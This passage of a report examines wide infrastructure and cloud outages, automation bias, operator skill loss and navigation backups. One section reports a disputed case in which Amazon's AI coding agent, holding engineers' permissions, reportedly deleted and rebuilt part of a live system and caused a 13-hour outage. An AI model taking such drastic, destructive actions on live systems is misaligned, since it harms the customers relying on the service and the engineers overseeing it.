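The Iberian blackout was a cascade with a common-mode element. Manufacturers' data showed that many small solar installations had disconnected because of high voltage, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. These installations could disconnect even while the voltage on the main transmission lines was within its limits. Thousands of rooftop units with similar settings can respond to the same voltage rise at almost the same moment.

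Protective equipment cut the lines to France as the Spanish grid collapsed, so the blackout spread little further. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records only short disturbances in a small area of south-west France. The panel's list of causes includes no machine-learning component, satellite fault or false measurement. The protective equipment appears to have correctly measured a voltage that was too high.

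### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Software can reach every customer directly, whereas the faults in the electrical cases had to spread through wires. CrowdStrike sells a security program that many airlines, hospitals and banks run on their Windows computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent these computers a small file of new rules for spotting attacks at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024.

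One of the new rules needed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) describes this mismatch as the most prominent of several shortcomings. When the program looked for the missing input, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers crashed and restarted repeatedly.

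CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That stopped new crashes but did little for computers that already had the file, because they crashed before they could download the correction. Staff had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the file's release.

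The failure was common-mode, because each computer crashed on its own copy of the file, regardless of whether others crashed. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* supports this reading, since it reports that Linux and macOS computers did not use the file and were unaffected. A hospital with a mix of operating systems could keep some computers working, while one that relied on spare Windows computers could not.

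CrowdStrike's product does use machine learning, but this file contained matching rules, and the error was an ordinary programming mistake. *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (CrowdStrike, 2024) describes a check the company has since added to stop the program from reading past the end of its inputs. The company also decided to release such files in stages. If it had sent the file to 1% of computers first and waited two hours, about 80,000 would have crashed.

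### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out unwanted visitors. Its failure on 18 November 2025 is the only one of these wide outages that directly involved a learned component. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or an automated program (a bot). Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* notes that the system scores each request.

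The model needs a file that lists its inputs, and Cloudflare sends a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to a database's permissions duplicated entries in the file, which doubled its size. *Cloudflare Incident* (2025), a summary by an outside engineer, gives the limit as 200 inputs. The program that handles web traffic crashed when it received a file above its limit, and visitors saw error pages.

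The size limit was a sanity check, and it worked, but the program had no fallback when a file failed it. It could have kept using the previous file, which was a few minutes old but otherwise fine. The database sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and staff at first suspected an attack. Engineers stopped the new files and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the outage began.

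An older version of the traffic program received the same bad file that crashed the newer one, but it kept running. It gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block likely bots turned away real people. The model never got as far as making a prediction, so the failure was not a prediction error. A conventional filter that needed a regularly updated file could have failed in the same way.

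Most of the damage was common-mode, since one file reached every machine. Some of it then cascaded. For example, customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had gone down.

### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other companies. On 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region. InfoQ (2025) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's internet addresses.

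A program that wants to use DynamoDB first looks up its name to get the numerical address of a server. Servers come and go all the time, so Amazon's software keeps rewriting the list of addresses. Several copies of this software run at once in case one fails, and two of them got out of step:

1. The first copy was running unusually late and still held an old list.
2. The second copy put a new list into use and began deleting old ones.
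3. The first copy overwrote the new list with its old one. It had checked that its list was current, but it had done so before the delay.
4. The second copy deleted the old list, which was now the one in use.

The database's name then led to no address. The automated system could not repair this, so engineers had to restore the list themselves.

The outage continued for more than 11 hours after the database recovered. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says both the database errors and the wider event began at 11:48 pm Pacific time, but the errors ended at 2:40 am and the event at 2:20 pm. Amazon's system for renting out servers had used the database to track which machines were available. When the database returned, so many machines tried to report back at once that the tracking system could not keep up. Another automatic system later tested new servers before their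 network connections were ready, recorded working ones as faulty and took them out of use. Engineers resolved the problems by limiting new requests and switching off some of the automatic removals.

This is the clearest cascade among the computing failures, and it involved neither a machine-learning component nor any input from outside Amazon. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, lists Signal and Snapchat among the thousands of sites and apps affected. It criticizes Amazon's summary for not explaining why recovery took so long.

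### Microsoft and American air traffic, November 2026

Two more recent outages began within a day of each other. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. The servers that direct incoming traffic had contained a software defect since July, and about 14% of them were already offline for another reason. When some of the others stopped responding, an automatic system moved their traffic to healthy servers, which spread the problem. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that more than 80% of the servers stopped responding at the worst point.

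During Microsoft's Outlook outage, each server failure left more work for the remaining servers, as happens with overloaded power lines. A mechanism that should have contained the failure also did not work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, and Microsoft now plans to divide its servers into smaller, more separate groups.

The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States because controllers were receiving unreliable information. Old communications equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. The FAA stabilized the network by blocking the two sites involved, one of which was getting a new router. It reported about 12,462 cancelled flights. The FAA's head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", although investigators were still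 looking for the root cause. Microsoft likewise ruled out AI agents.

### An AI agent at Amazon, December 2025

In one disputed case, an AI system is said to have caused an outage by its own action. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* describes how Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending, was interrupted for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt part of the system it was working on.

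The Financial Times based the story on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Decoder reports that one senior employee told the newspaper there had been at least two such outages, "small but entirely foreseeable". A repost of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, adds that the agents had the same permissions as the engineers using them and that nobody else had to approve the changes.

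Amazon calls the December interruption an extremely limited event and blames an engineer's misconfigured access controls. It says that any developer tool could have caused the same problem, and that the report of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. But it now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than they appear to. A person gave the agent too much access and, if the employees are right, the agent then chose a drastic way to do its task. Amazon's explanation would be more convincing if the company had published its internal report. But even by the employees' account, the damage stayed within one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, so the incident is weak evidence that AI agents cause wide outages. An agent with the same permissions on a more central service, such as the database that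 failed in October, could have done much more harm.

### The cases side by side

The last column covers satellites and sensors as well as learned components.

| Case | Trigger | Automatic step that widened it | What stopped it | Type | Learned component or outside input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | Lines touched trees while alarms were down | Relays mistook overloads for faults | Separation of the Northeast; stronger networks nearby | Cascade after a shared cause | Wrong line status disabled state estimation |
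| Virginia, July 2024 | Short circuit on one line | Data centres counted three voltage drops and left | Operators lowered the voltage; staff reconnected sites | Common-mode | Accurate voltage readings |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage swings and poor voltage control | Generators disconnected as voltage rose | Protection cut the lines to France | Cascade, partly common-mode | Accurate voltage readings, as far as is known |
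| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty rules file | Immediate release to all customers | Withdrawal of the file; repairs by hand | Common-mode | None in the faulty part |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Two copies of address software out of step | Deletion of the list in use; overload during recovery | Engineers restored addresses and limited requests | Cascade | None |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database change doubled a file | Release to the whole network | Return to an old file | Common-mode, then some cascading | Input file for a learned bot detector |
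| Amazon, December 2025 (disputed) | AI agent with too much access | None known | Damage stayed in one service | Neither | AI coding agent |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Hidden defect and reduced capacity | Traffic moved to healthy servers | Restarts and a software fix | Cascade | None |

None of the eight outages involved a satellite. Systems without learned components can still fail widely, and engineers' usual remedies for these outages would apply with or without machine learning.

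The two worst software releases, from CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, reached everyone at once. Both companies had a reason for this, because a security rule is most useful before attackers have time to adapt. That speed is hard to justify for a pump controller or a demand forecast, where an update can usually wait a week. Software can also fail on many machines at once without a new update. Microsoft's defect had been on its servers unnoticed for about four months, so a week's trial on a few of them would probably have found nothing.

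Identical protection settings did similar harm in the electrical cases. Engineers had chosen each setting to protect a line, a generator or a data centre, and few had asked what would happen if all of them acted together. Varying the settings can help. If 50 data centres using 30 megawatts each all disconnect at the third voltage drop in a minute, the grid loses 1,500 megawatts of demand. If half of them had been set to wait for a fifth drop, the loss in the Virginia event would have been 750 megawatts, because no minute contained five drops. Those that wait are slightly more exposed to bad power, so somebody has to persuade or compel their owners to accept the risk.

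Missing checks were a direct cause of the CrowdStrike crash, but a check alone is not enough. Cloudflare's program detected the oversized file and MISO's software detected the wrong line status, but neither system had a useful way to carry on after the check failed. Amazon's late copy had verified its list, but the check was out of date by the time the software acted on it. Like the Cloudflare and MISO systems, a learned controller needs a fallback for when it rejects a suspicious reading.

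Recovery was slow where it depended on what had failed. FirstEnergy's backup server received the same stalled program as the main one. CrowdStrike's correction could not reach computers that failed to start, and Amazon's servers needed the database before they could return to service. In the beta-factor calculation for backup clocks, the fraction of failures that both units share limits how much a duplicate can help, and that fraction is close to 100% when the backup copies the faulty program.

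### What the cases leave out

The table lists almost no faults that automation contained, because few organisations publish them. AWS promises a public summary only when a problem affects customers broadly and significantly. The December interruption fell below that threshold and would probably have stayed unknown if employees had not spoken to a newspaper. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that most power grid problems begin small and that operators can usually contain them if they act quickly.

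A list of large outages cannot show how likely a small fault is to spread, because it omits the faults that were contained. Suppose automatic systems handle 100,000 faults a year and one becomes a wide outage. The published record would include that outage, but not how many of the same faults would have spread if people had handled them by hand. If ten would have spread, automation has made wide outages ten times rarer, but if none would have, it has made them more common.

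The Virginia event is a useful exception, since NERC published a full review even though nobody lost power involuntarily. Even the size of such near misses can be uncertain. For a similar event in February 2025, PJM gives about 1.5 gigawatts, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as saying 1.8 gigawatts.

The quality of the inquiries varies too. Governments investigated the 2003 blackout and could criticise FirstEnergy by name, and grid operators from unaffected countries led the Iberian panel. CrowdStrike, Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft investigated themselves, and although they know their own software best, they also decide what to leave out of their reports.

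Independent investigators can also lack data. In its 472-page report on the Iberian blackout, the panel could not fully reconstruct the voltage swings in the minutes before the outage, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The grid had too few phasor measurement units, the satellite-timed instruments that would have recorded the swings.

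## Whether operators and backup systems can take over

People who expect failures to stay local and people who want to limit machine learning to giving advice both assume that a human operator or another source of time, position or communications can take over. That assumption may be wrong if the operator has not run the plant by hand for years or nobody has tested the backup.

### How automation erodes manual skill

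*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on this problem, argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, which often includes taking over in an emergency. As the automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over.

Bainbridge warned that operators can lose their skills after years of monitoring, even though handling a fault takes more skill than usual. Suppose the water in a tank is 10 cm too low, a pump raises it by 2 cm a minute, and the gauge in the control room lags by five minutes. An operator who knows the plant stops the pump after five minutes, when the level is right. An operator who has lost that knowledge may wait for the gauge to show the right level and stop the pump after ten minutes, when the water is 10 cm too high.

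Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller hasn't had time to do this. A waterworks might allow enough time to catch up, but in Virginia in 2024 the data centres left the grid within a minute and a half. Bainbridge concluded that failures that happen within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

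Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but operators must notice when the alarms themselves stop working, which FirstEnergy's operators failed to do in 2003. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller can make up for a leak by running a pump harder, which keeps the water level normal until the pump reaches its limit.

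These problems remain even when automation only gives advice. According to Bainbridge, people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in diagnosing faults. If they can't follow how the computer reached its decision, they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She was writing about conventional process control, but a neural network's decisions are usually even harder to follow.

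She recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practice regularly on a simulator. A simulator can teach general strategies but can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The paper draws on earlier studies of skill and attention and doesn't measure how often operators fail in real emergencies. Its warning about retirement still matters because the first automated plants relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and the staff who replaced them never had that experience.

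### How many plants could run by hand

SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed 696 industrial practitioners for its 2026 report. Only 15% said their critical processes could keep producing safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. These answers show widespread uncertainty, but they do not show that 85% of plants would stop.

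Accounts also differ on who answered the survey. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* calls them IT and security professionals. The difference matters because a security specialist could easily be unsure whether colleagues can run a pump by hand. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* gives the same 40%. Claroty sponsored the survey and sells security products, so it has an interest in worrying results.

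SANS also asked a smaller group of security chiefs what would happen if attackers fully compromised their companies' IT systems. All expected production to continue, with 38% expecting it to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily under manual control. These answers are compatible with the practitioners' doubts, although Help Net Security contrasts the two, because an isolated plant can still have its automation and "temporarily" may mean less than 48 hours.

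Earlier surveys produced much higher figures because their questions were less demanding. In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reported that 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate by hand. Neither survey figure specified 48 hours of operation, so the later figure of 15% is not evidence of a decline.

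Running by hand for two days is a demanding test mainly because of staffing. Suppose a waterworks needs ten qualified people at a time to run by hand. With 12-hour shifts, it needs 20 a day. If each person can work four days a week, it needs 35 to continue for more than a few days. A company with 20 could pass a one-day drill but run short before the end of the week. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing just one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

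### Operators who accept wrong advice

Even in a well-staffed control room, operators may fail to correct a machine's wrong advice. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: overlooking a problem that the system did not flag, and acting on its incorrect advice. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

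Experts can make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

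The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more reassuring. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did work similar to their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Expertise and responsibility probably help, but the radiologists had at least the expertise and still followed much of the bad advice.

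Control-room experiments are more relevant to infrastructure. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group followed on-screen procedures, while another also had an AI system that suggested the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. In such simulations, decision support can improve operators' performance and reduce their workload, but it may also leave them less aware of what the plant is doing. Few control-room studies seem to deliberately give operators wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

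Two experiments on other tasks show what such research would need to include. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested people choosing manoeuvres for a ship, and made the automated advice wrong more often on harder problems. This is realistic, and it makes the advice least reliable where people find it hardest to check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, counted how often people followed incorrect advice, but not how often they missed something because the system did not flag it.

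The value of a human check depends on how many of the model's errors it catches. Suppose an operator working alone makes two wrong decisions in 100, and a model gives wrong advice five times in 100. An operator who catches four of those five errors and otherwise follows the advice makes one wrong decision. An operator who catches only one makes four, twice as many as without the model. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers recommend testing people and algorithms together, on cases where the algorithm's advice is good, mediocre and poor.

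### Backups that worked at Denver and Dallas

Pilots have had more chances than most operators to use a backup during real disruptions. London Economics found that interference at two American airports caused no unusual delays, and The Space Review's *Staying on course* describes both events. In January 2022, a transmitter near Denver accidentally disrupted GPS for 33 hours, at altitudes up to 36,000 feet. That October, interference from an unknown source lasted about 24 hours around Dallas-Fort Worth. Aircraft that lost GPS on approach used ground-based radio beacons and landing systems instead.

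The airport in Tartu, Estonia, had no such equipment. In April 2024, interference temporarily halted its only international route, to Finland, and the airport then began reinforcing its ground equipment.

The American tests were incomplete because many pilots got GPS back once they landed. Satellite trackers on baggage carts and other ground vehicles probably kept working, so the airports did not have to manage without them. The United States plans to close many of its ground beacons, keeping enough that no aircraft is more than 100 nautical miles from an airport that still has them. One aircraft can manage that distance, but if a large airport lands 90 aircraft an hour and the nearest airport with beacons can take 30, the other 60 would have to wait or go elsewhere.

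### Authenticated Galileo signals

Galileo's free authentication service, which the European Union declared operational in July 2025, lets a suitable receiver check that navigation data really came from Galileo:

1. The satellite sends its data with a short code, calculated from the data and a secret key.
2. About 30 seconds later, it reveals the key.
3. The receiver confirms that the key belongs to Galileo, recalculates the code and compares the two.

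A forger would have to produce the right code before the key became public. With a 40-bit code, a random guess has a one in 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) chance of being right. The receiver also needs a roughly accurate clock of its own. Otherwise an attacker could wait for the key, use it to sign false data and send that data to a receiver whose clock was running late.

Galileo's authentication service works worldwide and does not change the system's normal accuracy, which is typically a few metres or better. It does not protect against jamming, and it authenticates the message but not its time of arrival. An attacker can therefore record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it a millisecond later. The authentication code will still be correct, but the receiver's time may be wrong by a millisecond. Authentication also could not have prevented an error like the one in January 2016, when real GPS satellites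 broadcast a false correction.

### eLoran

Enhanced Loran, or eLoran, is a modern form of a radio navigation system from the Second World War. Stations on land send pulses at around 100 kilohertz, and a receiver compares their arrival times, much as it would with satellites. A receiver that doesn't know the time needs signals from three stations to find its position, but a receiver at a known location can get the time from a single station.

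eLoran pulses can follow the ground for over 1,000 km and are far stronger than satellite signals. Their wavelength is about 3 km, compared with 19 cm for the main GPS signal. Transmitting efficiently at that wavelength requires an enormous antenna, so a pocket jammer would be of little use against eLoran beyond a very short range.

eLoran signals slow down slightly over land. An uncorrected delay of one microsecond makes the measured distance 300 metres too long. Engineers therefore survey these delays and broadcast local corrections, which can bring accuracy to about 10 to 20 metres near a port. Corrected time can be accurate to about a tenth of a microsecond, which is enough for base stations that share a frequency. eLoran does not give height, so it can't fully replace GPS for an aircraft.

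Kassas reports in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that the United Kingdom, France, Saudi Arabia, Russia, South Korea and China are deploying or modernising Loran, though not all of them necessarily have a complete service yet. After several European countries closed their stations at the end of 2015, Britain's one remaining transmitter could supply time but not position. Loran stations also need electricity and good atomic clocks. If operators set those clocks by GPS, a long satellite fault could eventually affect Loran too.

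### Navigating by other signals, or by none

A receiver can also use signals meant for communications. Mobile phone masts have known locations, so a receiver can work out its position by estimating its distance from several of them. Using signals from 4G and 5G masts, Kassas and his laboratory located drones to within less than a metre, aircraft to within about a metre, and cars almost precisely enough to identify their lane. They did not need the phone companies' help, and some of their tests took place during GPS jamming. But coverage ends a short way out to sea, and the masts need power and often time signals from satellites.

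Communications satellites can serve as a backup for navigation at sea. A satellite's signal arrives at a slightly higher frequency as it approaches and a lower one as it moves away. The receiver tracks these changes and combines them with the satellite's orbit to calculate its own position. Kassas's team reached metre-level accuracy with Starlink signals, and recently navigated a ship off Greenland using low-orbit satellites. These demonstrations are promising, but shipping companies cannot rely on the method today. Many of the satellites use GPS to find their own position, and a software failure can disable a whole constellation, as happened to Starlink in 2025.

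Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so nobody can jam them, but their errors grow quickly. With a constant acceleration error b, the position error after time t is roughly

position error = ½bt²

A position estimate from a modest inertial sensor with an error of 0.01 metres per second squared would be off by half a metre after ten seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes. Airliners and large ships carry much better and more expensive systems, and cars can add measurements from their wheels. Inertial sensors do not supply the exact time, and false satellite corrections can corrupt them, as in some aircraft.

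### A second communications provider

Operators can already buy a second communications link, such as a mobile connection for a wind farm that normally uses a satellite. A mobile connection would probably have kept many of Enercon's turbines in contact during the Viasat attack, because the attackers disabled only one company's modems.

Two providers may still share a mast, a cable duct, a power supply or a timing source. If both use masts with four-hour batteries, a 12-hour power cut leaves the site without a link for eight hours. An operator therefore has to trace both routes to the site rather than rely on having two contracts. A second link also gives intruders another way in, which is a reason to restrict what it can do.

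A phone company can also supply time over its cables. This protects a site from local jamming and spoofing, but not from an error in GPS itself unless the company's clock is independent of it.

In the table, "partly" means that the backup works only for a while, in some places or against some attacks.

| Backup | Lost time | False time | Lost position | False position | Lost link | Dependence it may share with the original |
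|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated Galileo | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Satellite time; same jammed frequencies |
| eLoran | Yes | Yes | Yes, without height | Yes, without height | No | Power; satellite time at some stations |
| Mobile phone masts | Partly | Partly | On land | On land | No | Power, network and satellite time |
| Communications satellites | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Network; satellite time |
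| Inertial sensors | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | False satellite corrections |
| Second provider | If it carries time | If its clock is independent | No | No | Yes | Power, network and satellite time |

The entries for eLoran apply only if the site is within range of enough working stations. Navigation signals from communications satellites do not restore a lost data link, although an operator could use a satellite data service as its second provider. For a fixed site such as a substation, a local holdover clock is often the simplest protection against losing the time signal.

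### Who should pay

Supporters of public funding argue that a navigation signal can serve extra users at no extra cost, and that its owner can't easily charge everyone who benefits. Suppose a national eLoran network costs £30 million a year and saves each of 1,000 companies £50,000. They would save £50 million in total, but none would build the network alone. London Economics also found that companies may buy too little resilient timing because other people bear much of the damage, which supports the case for public funding.

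Those who think users should pay reply that a company knows its own needs best. If a £10,000 clock could protect each of the same 1,000 companies as well as the network would, the clocks would cost £10 million in total, a third of the cost of the network. A free public signal might also discourage companies from buying clocks and leave them dependent on another shared system. RAND's doubts about a national backup also support leaving the cost to users.

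The argument for public money seems stronger for navigation than for timing at fixed sites, because a clock is little help to a ship that has lost its position. Even for navigation, governments can require companies to have backups and let them recover the cost through customers' bills. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, proposes making operational resilience a central aim of American AI security policy. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration are based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Kassas thinks wider use of alternative signals is now a matter of policy, but his laboratory would benefit from a decision to fund them.

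### What a full-scale exercise would have to measure

Most of these disagreements concern systems that operators could test. In the 2026 SANS survey, 46% of organisations that fully included industrial systems in their recovery plans and tested those plans at least once a year expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are self-assessments, and well-run organisations may test more often, so the difference does not show how much testing helps.

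Exercises also have to include the people who would keep the process running by hand. Security chiefs told SANS that 83% of their discussion-based exercises required IT security staff, but only 58% required plant managers, engineers and operators. Discussions can reveal problems such as a missing phone number, but they don't test whether an operator can control the pumps manually.

A full-scale exercise would remove the satellite time, positions or data link from a real site, with the normal automation ready to return if the situation became unsafe. A simulator or an isolated part of the plant would be safer for testing false readings and wrong advice. For both, the organisers would need to record:

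- how long staff took to notice the fault, and how many false readings or wrong recommendations they accepted;
- how much water, electricity or traffic the site could handle by hand, for how many hours and with how many people;
- how far clocks and positions drifted, and how long batteries and fuel lasted;
- whether any backup failed along with the system it was supposed to replace;
- how long the site took to clear its backlog and return to normal.

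An exercise to test whether operators and backup systems can take over should last at least as long as the failure it simulates, because organisers would learn little about a 48-hour outage from a two-hour drill. It should also include an ordinary night shift, since the most experienced staff may not be on duty when a fault occurs. For a robotaxi company, the organisers should interrupt many cars at once and measure the queue for remote staff.

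Even good results from a few sites would leave considerable doubt. If ten randomly chosen waterworks all passed, engineers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of similar sites would fail, because

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testing sites one at a time would also miss any competition between them for the same generators, fuel lorries or repair crews. Measuring that competition would require a test in which several companies lose the same input on the same day.
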